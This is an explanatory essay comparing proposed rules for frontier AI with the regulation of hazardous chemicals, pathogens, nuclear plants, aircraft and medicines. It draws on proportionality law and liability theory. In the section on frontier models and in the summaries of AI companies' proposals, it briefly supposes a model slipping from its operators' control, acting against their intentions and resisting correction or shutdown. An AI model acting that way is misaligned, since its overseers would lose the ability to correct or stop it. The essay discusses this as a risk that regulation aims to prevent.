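# Should AI Be Regulated Like Chemical, Biological and Nuclear Hazards? Proportionality in AI Regulation

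## What proportionate regulation means

Regulation is proportionate when its burdens match the danger it addresses. People disagree about how large that danger is for artificial intelligence (AI). Some legislators, researchers and heads of AI companies want governments to regulate frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, about as seriously as nuclear materials or aircraft. Others reply that current models lack the abilities that would justify such rules, or that the comparison is misleading.

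The dispute is partly about facts and partly about what "risk" and "proportionate" mean. Safety regulators and courts use these words more precisely than most people do.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

OPSS, Britain's product safety regulator, defines a hazard in its 2021 risk lexicon as "a potential source of harm", and grades it by how bad the harm could be and how many people it could affect. Harm is the damage itself, such as injury, illness, a ruined building or lost money. A steel drum of chlorine in a warehouse is a hazard even if nothing ever goes wrong with it. Chlorine disinfects water. It is also about 2.4 times heavier than air, and breathing it can cause anything from mild irritation to rapid death, according to *Chlorine*, an entry in the hazard listings of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR).

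SETAC, a society of environmental toxicologists and chemists, describes exposure as how much of a chemical a person, animal or plant comes into contact with, and how often. While the drum stays sealed, nobody is exposed. If a valve cracks, the gas spreads along the floor and the warehouse staff breathe it in. *Chlorine*, a fact sheet from ATSDR, the American agency for toxic substances, explains that how badly they are harmed depends on the dose and the duration. The hazard has not changed, because the gas is the same, but the leak raises the risk, which is the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

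A regulator can therefore reduce a risk without removing the hazard. HSA's *Hazard and Risk*, a guide from the Irish workplace safety authority, gives the example of a wet floor behind a barrier. The floor is still slippery, but nobody walks on it. The guide ranks removing the hazard first, then replacing it with something milder, then isolating it, with masks and gloves last. Removing lead from petrol, for example, ended the risk of chronic lead poisoning for petrol-station attendants in Ireland. But HSA always rates airborne asbestos as high risk, because one exposure may be enough to cause a fatal lung disease.

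Definitions of risk differ slightly between agencies. *About Risk Assessment*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), defines risk as the chance of harmful effects from exposure, with little emphasis on severity. OPSS includes the size of the hazard in its definition, which suits the AI dispute better because much of that dispute concerns harms that may be improbable but would be very large. OPSS also says that where no accident record exists, experts must estimate the likelihood, give their reasons and state how unsure they are. There is a long accident record for chlorine but hardly any for the worst harms that people fear from AI.

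### The three-step test

Proportionality is a legal test for whether a rule goes too far. Remien (2012), in *Principle of Proportionality*, traces the European Union's version mainly to German administrative law. Under the test the EU's Court of Justice applied in *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), a ban on an economic activity must be appropriate and necessary for a legitimate aim, the legislator must choose the least onerous of the measures that would work, and the disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. The legal theorist Alexy, in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, calls the steps suitability, necessity and proportionality in the narrower sense, the last of which is balancing.

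Suppose a town council bans storing chlorine within 500 metres of a school. The aim of keeping the gas away from children is legitimate.

A rule is suitable if it advances its aim at all. The ban passes this test if the drums can leak, but it would fail for drums that the owner has emptied and washed. Alexy points out that few real laws fail, because most do at least some good. His example of one that failed is a German law that required people to take a shooting exam even if they wanted only a falconry licence. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the requirement down because it saw no connection between shooting and falconry.

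A rule is necessary only if no gentler rule would work equally well. If a gas-tight room with leak detectors would protect the children just as reliably, the council must drop the ban and require the room instead. The German court struck down a ban on puffed-rice Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses for this reason. The ban was meant to keep shoppers from mistaking them for chocolate, and the court held that a label would be enough. But a gas-tight room can fail in ways that distance cannot, and if it protects the children even slightly less well, the ban passes this step. Similarly, a voluntary AI commitment is lighter than licensing, which forbids an activity until an authority permits it, but it rules out licensing at this step only if it is as effective.

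Balancing then compares what the rule costs with what it achieves. If the drum belongs to a dealer in swimming-pool supplies who can rent a shed across town, the cost is small. If it belongs to a waterworks that cannot move, the town may be giving up clean water. Alexy's rule is that the more a measure damages one interest, the more important the other interest must be. He writes this as a formula, which with slightly simplified symbols runs:

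W = (I₁ × A₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × A₂ × R₂)

The top line describes the interest that the rule damages, here the firm's freedom to trade. The bottom line describes the interest that would suffer without the rule, here the children's safety. I is how serious the damage is, and Alexy suggests 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. A is how much the interest matters in general, and R is how reliable the factual assumptions are. The firm's interest prevails if W is above 1, and the children's prevails if W is below 1. If W is exactly 1, the two are tied and the legislator may choose.

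An example with invented numbers shows how R affects the result. Suppose both interests matter equally in general, the ban would hurt the firm moderately (2), and a leak would endanger the children seriously (4). With solid evidence on both sides (R = 1), W is 2/4, or 0.5, and the ban stands. If nobody is sure the gas could reach the school, and the council lowers the reliability of that claim to 0.5, W rises to 1 and the council may choose whether to ban. At 0.25, W is 2 and the ban falls, even though the possible leak is just as serious as before. Much of the dispute over frontier models is similar, in that one side points to the severity of the possible harm and the other to the reliability of the claim that models could cause it.

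Alexy agrees with critics that judges do not do sums. He says each number stands for a statement, such as "this interference is serious", which somebody has to defend by argument. The German court argued in this way when a satirical magazine had to pay damages to a paraplegic reserve officer for two jibes. It treated the award as a serious interference with free expression. The first jibe was one of a series of similar jokes, and the court found that it harmed the officer moderately at most, so damages for it were unconstitutional. The second was a slur about his disability. The court found that this harm was as serious as the interference with free expression, so it let the lower court's decision stand.

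Courts vary greatly in how strictly they apply the proportionality test. Remien reports that the Court of Justice examines member states' laws closely and puts the burden of proof on the state. It has been far more lenient with the EU's own legislation, and in a dispute over banana imports it asked only whether the measure was "manifestly inappropriate". A court can therefore uphold an AI law that is still disproportionate in the sense that legislators argue about.

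### Risk-based regulation and cost-benefit analysis

"Risk-based" regulation is a narrower idea than proportionate regulation. OPSS uses the term for regulation that sets priorities based on risk assessments. In practice this often means sorting things into tiers, as the EU's AI Act does. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), sees proportionality in those tiers because lesser risks attract lighter duties. The tiers are proportionate in that sense, but sorting only helps an authority decide where to look first. It does not establish that the duties in the top tier are the lightest ones that would work, or that their benefits justify the burden. A council could grade every chemical store in town accurately and still impose duties on the owners of the most dangerous ones that do nothing to make them safer.

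In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Kaminski adds a criticism of risk regulation as a whole. Regulators who take this approach usually assume that the technology will be used and ask how to fix it, when sometimes the better question is whether to use it at all. They also handle measurable harms better than unmeasurable ones, and can present policy choices as technical findings.

Cost-benefit analysis also differs from the legal test in that the analyst puts a money value on every gain and loss and picks the option with the largest surplus. Suppose a disastrous leak has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cause €1 billion in damage, an expected loss of €1 million a year. A ban that removes the whole risk for €2 million a year costs more than it saves. A gas-tight room that removes nine-tenths of the risk for €100,000 a year leaves a surplus of €800,000, so the analyst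 chooses the room. A judge could not reject the ban as unnecessary, because the room is less protective, and would have to weigh the ban's benefits against its burdens. The analyst's choice also depends heavily on the estimated chance of a leak. If it is really one in 50, the ban has the slightly larger surplus, €18 million against €17.9 million for the room.

### Rules before harm and rules after it

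The council could also leave the firm alone unless someone is injured, and then make it pay. Permits, compulsory tests, inspections and bans apply before any harm occurs, while liability (a court orders whoever caused the harm to compensate the victims) and penalties apply afterwards. The advantages of waiting are that officials don't have to predict anything and that the firm, which probably knows its own drums better than they do, decides how to keep them safe.

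Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that the choice between liability and regulation should depend on four things: whether the regulator or the firm knows more about the danger, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. He concludes that liability suits ordinary accidents, and that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment call for regulation as well as liability.

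Suppose a firm worth €10 million stores gas that could do €1 billion of damage, and the chance of an accident is one in 1,000 each year. The firm's own expected loss is only €10,000 a year, because it cannot lose more than it has, while the town's is nearly €1 million. A safety device that costs €50,000 a year would be well worth it for the town, but the firm does not buy it because it costs five times the firm's own expected loss. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the problem to frontier AI and considers compulsory insurance as a remedy. The insurer charges a premium that reflects the risk, so the firm pays for that risk every year. The law has to compel the purchase, since a firm gains nothing by insuring against losses it would not have to bear. The paper cites empirical studies of environmental liabilities that found strong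 evidence of the judgment-proof problem. It also notes that frontier AI has not yet produced frequent disasters, which presumably gives an insurer little to base a premium on.

Liability is an inadequate remedy for irreversible harm even when the firm is rich, because no payment can bring back the dead. Liability for AI also faces more ordinary obstacles, several of which Kaminski lists. Victims may be unable to show how an opaque system caused their injury, its programmers may not have been able to foresee the injury, and expert evidence is expensive. She does not think rules set in advance solve everything, since they seldom compensate anyone and lack the feedback that lawsuits provide.

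*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) accepts that compensation law comes too late to prevent every harm and calls for regulation alongside it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that legal and policy scholars have paid too little attention to what happens after harm, which matters because some harms emerge only in real-world use and prior checklists cannot reliably anticipate them. Both can be right, but requiring everyone to get permission first needs a special justification, and EU case law sets a standard for it. Remien reports that a state may require prior authorisation only where a later check would come too late to be effective, and must set objective criteria that firms can know in advance. Supporters of the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of full proof is no reason to put off action against serious harm, would say that some AI models already meet that standard.

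### What a frontier model is, and which harms are at issue

A frontier model is general-purpose, so the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. It is built on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers called weights. The developer first adjusts the weights to make the network better at predicting the next fragment of text in a vast collection of writing and computer code. This takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. The developer then trains the model on sample answers and on tasks that people or other programs grade, until it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. Because developers don't write the model's abilities by hand, they discover many of them through testing, which can miss some.

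Developers release models in two main ways. Some keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests, so they can watch for misuse, close accounts or withdraw the model. Others publish the weights, after which anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and train away its refusals, and nobody can recall the copies. Publishing weights is a bit like opening the valve on a drum of chlorine that had been kept in a locked room, except that chlorine thins out as it spreads and a copied file does not. If a model is hazardous, publishing its weights is therefore the clearest case of a later check coming too late.

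People who want strict rules mostly worry about three routes to severe harm. A model might help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon by supplying knowledge that person lacked. It might find weaknesses in computer systems and write the code to exploit them, or carry out the attack itself. Or its operators might lose control of it, so that it acts against their intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. Weapons and most cyberattacks require someone who intends harm, so rules can restrict who gets access. Loss of control could happen without a malicious user and inside the developer's offices before any release, in which case a permit required only for release would come too late.

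Other harms are already happening. Criminals use AI to imitate voices and write convincing fraudulent messages. People use image generators to make sexual images of real children, and parents have sued chatbot companies over conversations that they say harmed their sons and daughters. On discrimination, Kaminski describes a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a program that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The program used past cost as a measure of need. Because less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, this reduced the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half.

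That program was an ordinary prediction tool, so a law confined to frontier models would have missed it. Researchers had measured its harm, so in Alexy's formula the evidence counts as highly reliable, and the dispute is over how much weight the harm deserves. Everyone agrees that an AI-assisted epidemic would be severe, but people disagree about the evidence for that risk.

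## How chemicals, pathogens, nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines are regulated

Governments regulate dangerous chemicals, pathogens, nuclear plants, aircraft and medicines differently. An American company needs a permit before it starts building a nuclear reactor, while a European company can start selling a new chemical once it has registered the required data. A hazard regime is the set of rules and agencies that govern one class of hazard. Regimes differ in their trigger (the measurable condition that brings a substance or firm under a set of duties), who has to prove what, who inspects, and what the authorities can stop.

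### Sites that store dangerous chemicals

On 10 July 1976 a reaction ran out of control at a chemical plant in Meda, in northern Italy, and a cloud containing dioxin spread over the neighbouring town of Seveso. Magenta (2026), in *Seveso, 50 years on*, names faster production and poorly managed procedures among the causes. No immediate deaths were reported, but according to the European Commission's *Seveso II General Presentation and Explanation of Requirements*, the cloud contaminated about ten square miles, more than 600 people had to leave their homes, and doctors treated as many as 2,000 for dioxin poisoning.

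The European Community adopted the first Seveso Directive in 1982, after almost three years of negotiation. Later accidents led to revisions. In 1984, a leak of methyl isocyanate at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,500 people. *The Seveso Directive* (2019), a summary by Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt, also mentions the explosions at Enschede and Toulouse. The current version is the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), usually called Seveso III.

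The directive applies to a site according to how much of a dangerous substance it holds. Each listed substance or class of substances usually has a lower and an upper threshold, and a site that reaches them becomes a "lower-tier" or an "upper-tier" establishment. The thresholds are 10 and 25 tonnes for chlorine, 50 and 200 tonnes for anhydrous ammonia (the water-free form used in large refrigeration plants), and 500 and 5,000 tonnes for methanol. Methyl isocyanate has a single threshold of 150 kilograms, and the dioxin released at Seveso has one of 1 kilogram. The directive defines risk as likelihood alone, so it accounts for severity mainly through these thresholds.

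Suppose a site holds 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia. Each amount is below its lower threshold, but the site could still release a great deal of toxic gas. The operator therefore has to divide each amount by its threshold and add the results:

6/10 + 25/50 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

The total is at least 1, so the site is in the lower tier. With the upper thresholds, the sum is 6/25 + 25/200, or 0.365, well short of the upper tier. If the operator never kept more than 4 tonnes of chlorine, the lower-tier sum would fall to 0.9 and the site would fall outside the directive, provided it held nothing else on the list. Operators do the sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards. Chlorine and ammonia count together because both are toxic to breathe.

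A lower-tier operator must tell the authority what it holds and write a policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier operator must also produce a safety report that identifies how a major accident could happen and shows that the operator has taken the necessary measures against one. It needs an emergency plan for the site, and the public authorities draw up another for the surrounding area. Neighbours, including schools and hospitals, must receive safety instructions without having to ask. Planning authorities must also take account of the need for safe distances between such sites and homes.

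The burden of proof is on the operator, who must be able to show at any time that it has taken all necessary measures. Inspectors visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least every three years, unless the authority has set another schedule after a systematic appraisal of the hazards. If the safety measures are seriously deficient, the authority must prohibit the use of the site or the part concerned. It may also do so if a report is late. The operator of a new upper-tier site must submit a safety report before construction or operation, and the authority must give its conclusions before the work begins. This comes close to licensing, although the directive does not require a permit.

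The European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025) puts the average number of major accidents at under 22 a year from 2019 to 2022. The directive covers more than 11,000 sites, so there is about one accident a year for every 500 sites. The Commission credits the directive with better safety, but it is assessing its own law, and accident counts also depend on reporting. Strict reporting requirements revealed about 130 major accidents in the first directive's early years. The Commission also acknowledges problems with inspections and with the testing of emergency plans for areas outside the sites.

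The directive deliberately excludes military sites, pipelines and the transport of chemicals between sites, which other laws cover. A tank of chlorine that counts towards the threshold in a warehouse therefore stops counting once it leaves on a train.

### Selling a new chemical

Seveso III deals with accidents at particular sites, while REACH, the EU's main law on chemical substances, deals with what companies may make and sell. Article 5 of REACH, formally *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), is headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance per year must register it and supply information about its properties and safe use. The company must supply more information at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes per year.

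The trigger is again a quantity, this time because a company knows how much of a new substance it plans to sell, while the substance's toxicity may be unknown until someone tests it. Tonnage is a rough guide to how many people might come into contact with the substance, but a small amount of something very poisonous may do more harm than a large amount of something mild. A company can get a five-year exemption from registration for product research if it notifies the European Chemicals Agency, which may require it to keep the substance away from the public.

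REACH is based on the precautionary principle and places the burden of proof on companies, according to the Cyprus Ministry of Labour and Social Insurance, which enforces the law in Cyprus. Companies carry that burden when they bring a substance to market, though registration does not mean that an official has found the substance safe. The burden partly shifts to the authorities when they want to restrict a substance already on sale. The European Commission's *REACH restriction procedures* explains that a member state, or the agency at the Commission's request, must first find a risk that is not adequately controlled and needs action across the EU. The proposal then goes to public consultation and to two expert committees. For some of the most worrying substances, REACH puts the burden back on the company, which must apply for permission to keep using them.

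The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA) requires less of companies at the start. A company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before it makes a new chemical and describe the planned volume, uses and likely exposure. It must also submit any test results it has, but TSCA, unlike REACH, does not require a minimum set of data.

The EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) explains that until 2016, a company could start manufacturing a new chemical when the review period ended unless the agency had found an unreasonable risk. EPA statistics show that the agency issued a risk determination for only about 20% of submissions and dropped the other 80% from further review. Congress changed the law in 2016, and the agency must now make a decision on every new chemical before it can go on sale. It may impose conditions or forbid production.

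TSCA treated older chemicals far more leniently than new ones, which needed a notice. When the EPA drew up its first inventory in the late 1970s, it listed about 62,000 chemicals already in use, without first reviewing their safety. The agency could still restrict them, but it had to justify doing so. In 1989 it banned most uses of asbestos, which was known to kill people. Two years later a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome adequate measure. This requirement was similar to the necessity step in European proportionality law. Congress removed the requirement in 2016, and in 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported.

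Congress is considering loosening the rules for new chemicals. Under a House draft of January 2026, the EPA could find that a chemical may present an unreasonable risk only if the risk was "more likely than not" to occur, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026). A Senate draft would change the test for a chemical from "will not present" an unreasonable risk to "is not likely to present" one, according to The New Lede's *Senate GOP backs speedier chemical reviews; Dems cite health risks*. These wordings matter for severe but improbable harms, because a chemical with a one in five chance of causing a disaster is not likely to cause one.

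At a Senate hearing in March 2026, the chemist Richard Engler, speaking for an industry coalition, argued that the EPA already restricts the vast majority of new chemicals, including some that are biodegradable and low-risk. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the programme under President Biden, replied that the draft legislation could prevent the agency from getting the data it needs. The National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026) reports that she also said about a quarter of the EPA's staff had left within a year. A strict law achieves little without staff to apply it, and if companies can't sell a chemical until the agency decides, a staff shortage also makes them wait longer.

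In April 2026 the European Commission dropped its planned revision of REACH, which would have been a large change in the other direction. The decision probably rules out a registration requirement for polymers, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

### Chemicals as weapons

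These laws mainly guard against accidents and ordinary exposure. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, addresses deliberate harm by forbidding states to develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons. It sorts the chemicals that need monitoring into three schedules.

Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists weapons such as sarin and mustard gas and some of their ingredients, which have little or no peaceful use. A state may hold at most one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as medical research or testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 lists chemicals with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which goes into inks and can also be turned into mustard gas. Schedule 3 lists chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics. A plant that makes more than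 30 tonnes of phosgene a year must report this to its government, which declares the plant to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. If the plant makes more than 200 tonnes a year, international inspectors may visit. Seveso III, the EU directive on industrial accidents, applies to a site with only 300 kilograms of phosgene, because a leak can kill people nearby even when the site holds far less gas than an army would need.

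Chlorine is not on any of the schedules because waterworks and factories need so much of it. The convention still covers it, because any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone intends to use it as one. This rule closes the gap that any list leaves, but it is hard to enforce because inspectors can measure quantities more easily than they can establish intent. The OPCW's investigators concluded that in 2018, five years after Syria joined the convention, its air force dropped chlorine cylinders on the town of Douma and killed 43 people. The organisation suspended some of Syria's rights as a member, but it cannot physically stop a government.

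In the United States, a separate programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), tried to keep terrorists away from chemicals. Companies reported their holdings of certain chemicals, and those at high risk had to carry out a security plan. Sites also had to vet prospective employees for links to terrorism, according to Kinnard and Santana's *The US government is eager to restore powers*. The programme ended on 28 July 2023 because Congress did not renew it. *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*, a notice from CISA, the cybersecurity agency that ran the programme, says CISA can no longer require reports, carry out inspections or enforce security plans.

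The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) records that the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) for two years. But the Senate blocked a motion to consider the bill two days before the deadline, and the programme lapsed. Senator Rand Paul objected to the burden on companies, and other members doubted that the programme worked or thought that it duplicated other rules. The chemical distributors' trade association had asked Congress to keep it, according to *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*, an account from MCAC, a Maryland security centre. Congress had not revived the programme by September 2025. Federal rules against chemical accidents remained in force, but an American site with enough chlorine to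 endanger a town no longer had to follow a security plan under CFATS.

### Pathogens

Regulators decide which rules apply to a virus or bacterium by looking at which organism it is and what scientists do with it. Weight would be a poor test, because a laboratory can grow a large amount from one vial.

American laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill. Level 3 is for those that can cause serious or fatal disease when people breathe them in, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. At level 4, which is used for viruses such as Ebola, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle the organism inside sealed cabinets. Two federal health agencies set out the levels in a manual, which is guidance, not law. Many laboratories have to follow it as a condition of public funding, but a privately funded laboratory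 that works with an unlisted microbe may face few federal biosafety rules.

The rules are much stricter for "select agents", a federal list of roughly 60 pathogens and toxins that includes anthrax, Ebola and the plague bacterium. Anyone who wants to hold one must register first, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. Inspectors from the health or agriculture department visit the laboratory. Small amounts of toxins, which cannot multiply, are exempt. The authorities can suspend a registration, and in 2019 they halted select agent work at the Army's main biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, partly because of problems with how it treated waste water.

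US rules on dangerous pathogens grew in response to misuse. In 1995 a man in Ohio ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial supplier, and Congress responded with rules on transfers. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to possession. The rules cover only listed organisms, which is a weakness if scientists can make new ones.

Two newer policies, both from 2024, were meant to deal with that problem. One, from May, required extra review of federally funded experiments that might make a pathogen more dangerous. Under the other, scientists with federal funding were to buy made-to-order DNA only from companies that compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This screening framework did not bind privately funded buyers, and no federal law required every company to screen.

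On 5 May 2025, one day before the research policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered his officials to replace it within 120 days and to revise the screening framework within 90. He also stopped federal funding for some dangerous research. Both deadlines passed without a new policy. The order was stricter in one respect than what it replaced, because it halted some experiments altogether, but it left laboratories and DNA companies unsure which rules would apply.

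### Nuclear plants and materials

Nuclear power comes closest to a complete system of prior permission. In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build and run a commercial reactor, and must show that the design and site are safe. Britain requires a site licence, with conditions that cover everything from staff training to dismantling the plant. The NRC stations inspectors permanently at operating plants and can shut a plant down, as it did in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where control room staff had been sleeping on duty.

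The Department of Energy sorts its own reactors, laboratories and weapons plants into hazard categories. Category 1 covers facilities where an accident could seriously affect people beyond the site, category 2 those where serious effects would stay on the site, and category 3 those where the effects would be confined to the immediate area. Analysts ignore most of the safety equipment when they assign a category, because they want to know what could happen if it failed. When a building contains several materials, they divide the amount of each by its threshold and add up the results, as under Seveso III.

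Separate international guidelines on the security of nuclear material put 2 kilograms of plutonium, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, in the category that needs the strongest protection, because someone could use such amounts towards a bomb. Most reactor fuel has too little uranium-235 for this, so a power station's fresh fuel is of little use to a bomb-maker, even though the station can be a serious accident hazard. In countries without nuclear weapons, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency also check that nobody has diverted material from peaceful use.

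American nuclear rules are changing as well. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and to reconsider its radiation standards, including the assumption that even a very small dose carries some risk. Commercial reactors would still need a licence, but if the NRC changed those standards, applicants would have to prove less to get one.

### Aircraft and medicines

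Pathogen and nuclear rules restrict who may have something dangerous. Millions of people use aircraft and medicines, so their regulators concentrate on proof of safety before sale and on problems that appear afterwards.

An American aircraft manufacturer must obtain a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for each new design by showing, with calculations and tests, that the design meets the safety standards. Each aircraft and each airline needs a certificate too. Once an aircraft is in service, manufacturers and airlines report defects, and the FAA can order repairs or ground every aircraft of that type.

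Congress created the Federal Aviation Agency in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, use this history to argue that strict rules help a technology flourish. They put the odds of a fatal crash at 1 in 25,000 on an American or Canadian flight in 1959 and 1 in 29 million on a flight in the United States or the EU in recent years, an improvement of more than a thousandfold. Regulation surely contributed, but so did more reliable engines, better navigation and what engineers learned from crashes, and the two figures don't show how much each contributed.

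Certification also depends on who does the checking. The FAA lets manufacturers' own employees carry out much of the work on its behalf because it has too few engineers to do it all. The Boeing 737 MAX needed FAA approval before it could enter service, but the agency's staff did not fully understand new software that could push the aircraft's nose down, and they certified the plane without catching the fault. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX a few days after China and several other countries did, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

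A company that wants to sell a medicine must test it on people, usually in three phases of increasing size, and show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it works and that its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA must agree before the trials begin and again before the drug goes on sale. Some side effects are too rare to show up among a few thousand patients, so companies must keep reporting side effects after approval, and the FDA can withdraw a drug.

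Congress built the drug approval system in stages. In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law then required companies to notify the FDA and submit evidence of safety, but a drug could go on sale automatically after a set period if the agency did not object. The next change followed the use of thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe physical abnormalities, according to Eguiluz and colleagues. In 1962 Congress began requiring proof that a drug works and the FDA's explicit approval. More than fifty years later, Congress made a similar change to chemical law by ending automatic entry for new chemicals.

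Most of the babies harmed by thalidomide were born outside the United States. The drug never went on general sale in the US because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the company for more evidence. The weaker 1938 law had largely worked because an official was prepared to use it, and Congress tightened it mainly in response to a disaster in other countries.

### Rules that came before the disaster

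Seveso III, modern drug law, the FAA and the select agent rules all originated in accidents or attacks, but governments have sometimes regulated before an accident. When Congress allowed private companies to own reactors in 1954, it required licences from the start, although no American nuclear power station was operating yet and no civilian reactor had harmed the public. The hazard was hardly speculative, because Congress had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

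Genetic engineering is an even clearer case of acting before harm has been shown. In 1974 biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, although nobody had been hurt. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued safety rules for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as experience suggested that most of the experiments were safer than scientists had feared. REACH and TSCA also require companies to act before anyone has shown that a new chemical is harmful, although both laws drew on long experience with other harmful chemicals.

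The table compares the main regimes. Except for the two EU laws and the Chemical Weapons Convention, the entries describe American rules.

| Regime | Trigger | Burden of proof | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seveso III | Tonnes of listed substances on a site | Operator must show that it has taken all necessary measures | Authority must prohibit use if measures are seriously deficient |
| REACH | One tonne a year per manufacturer or importer | Company supplies data to enter the market; authorities make the case for a restriction | No sale without registration; EU-wide restrictions |
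| TSCA, new chemicals | Any chemical not on the inventory, unless exempt | Company supplies the data it has; EPA must decide on the risk | Conditions, up to a ban on production |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Scheduled chemicals above set amounts; any toxic chemical meant as a weapon | States declare; inspectors verify | National law; OPCW can suspend a state's rights |
| CFATS, until July 2023 | Listed chemicals at high-risk sites | Site had to show that its security plan met the standards | None since the programme lapsed |
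| Select agents | Possession of a listed pathogen or toxin | Laboratory must register and pass checks | Suspension or loss of registration |
| Nuclear power | Building or running a reactor | Applicant must show that the design and site are safe | Refusal of a licence; order to shut down |
| Aircraft | New design, each aircraft, each airline | Manufacturer must show that the design meets the standards | Refusal of a certificate; grounding |
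| Medicines | Trials on people; sale | Company must show safety and effectiveness | Halt to trials; refusal or withdrawal of approval |

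## The argument for regulating AI as seriously as these hazards

Many people who want strict rules for AI point to reactors, pathogens or aircraft and ask why AI should get easier treatment. Their reasoning, the parity argument, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Hazards of similar size deserve similarly strict rules.
2. Frontier models can cause harm on the scale of those hazards, or help people cause it.
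3. The rules on frontier models are much weaker.
4. Governments should therefore tighten them.

Regulating AI as seriously as these hazards could mean light or strict rules, because the existing regimes range from registering a chemical to licensing a reactor. Supporters ask for different rules because they compare AI with different hazards.

### What supporters want

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which are useful but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. He wants rules like those of the FAA, the American aviation regulator. An independent body would test each model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The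 government could block or reverse a release, and developers would have to protect their model weights from theft and report serious incidents promptly. Amodei adds that the most powerful systems may soon be less like aircraft than like nuclear material that could be made into a weapon. Stricter rules might then be necessary, but he does not want them yet, because he thinks legislators who regulate a danger before they understand it tend to target the wrong things.

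By 30 November, Anthropic's CEO was calling for stricter regulation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that his new outline would require a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. The outline might also require the company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build a more advanced one. An assessment before training is closer to the rule for reactors, which requires permission before construction, than to the rules for aircraft.

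Anthropic's draft bill, which the company had shared with members of Congress by early November, is much milder than either comparison suggests. Developers would have to test their models and submit to regular outside review. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could stop a model only if officials could foresee that it might soon cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. The government would also have to show that the model is dangerous, whereas the FAA can ground an aircraft without a judge and requires the manufacturer to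 show that a new design is safe.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned American proposal that circulated in November 2026, compares AI directly with nuclear materials, dangerous pathogens and weapons. Federal agencies would have six months to publish a scale of AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies during model development, with full access to models and facilities. Companies that supply AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would have to disclose known dangers and could face penalties for knowingly hiding them.

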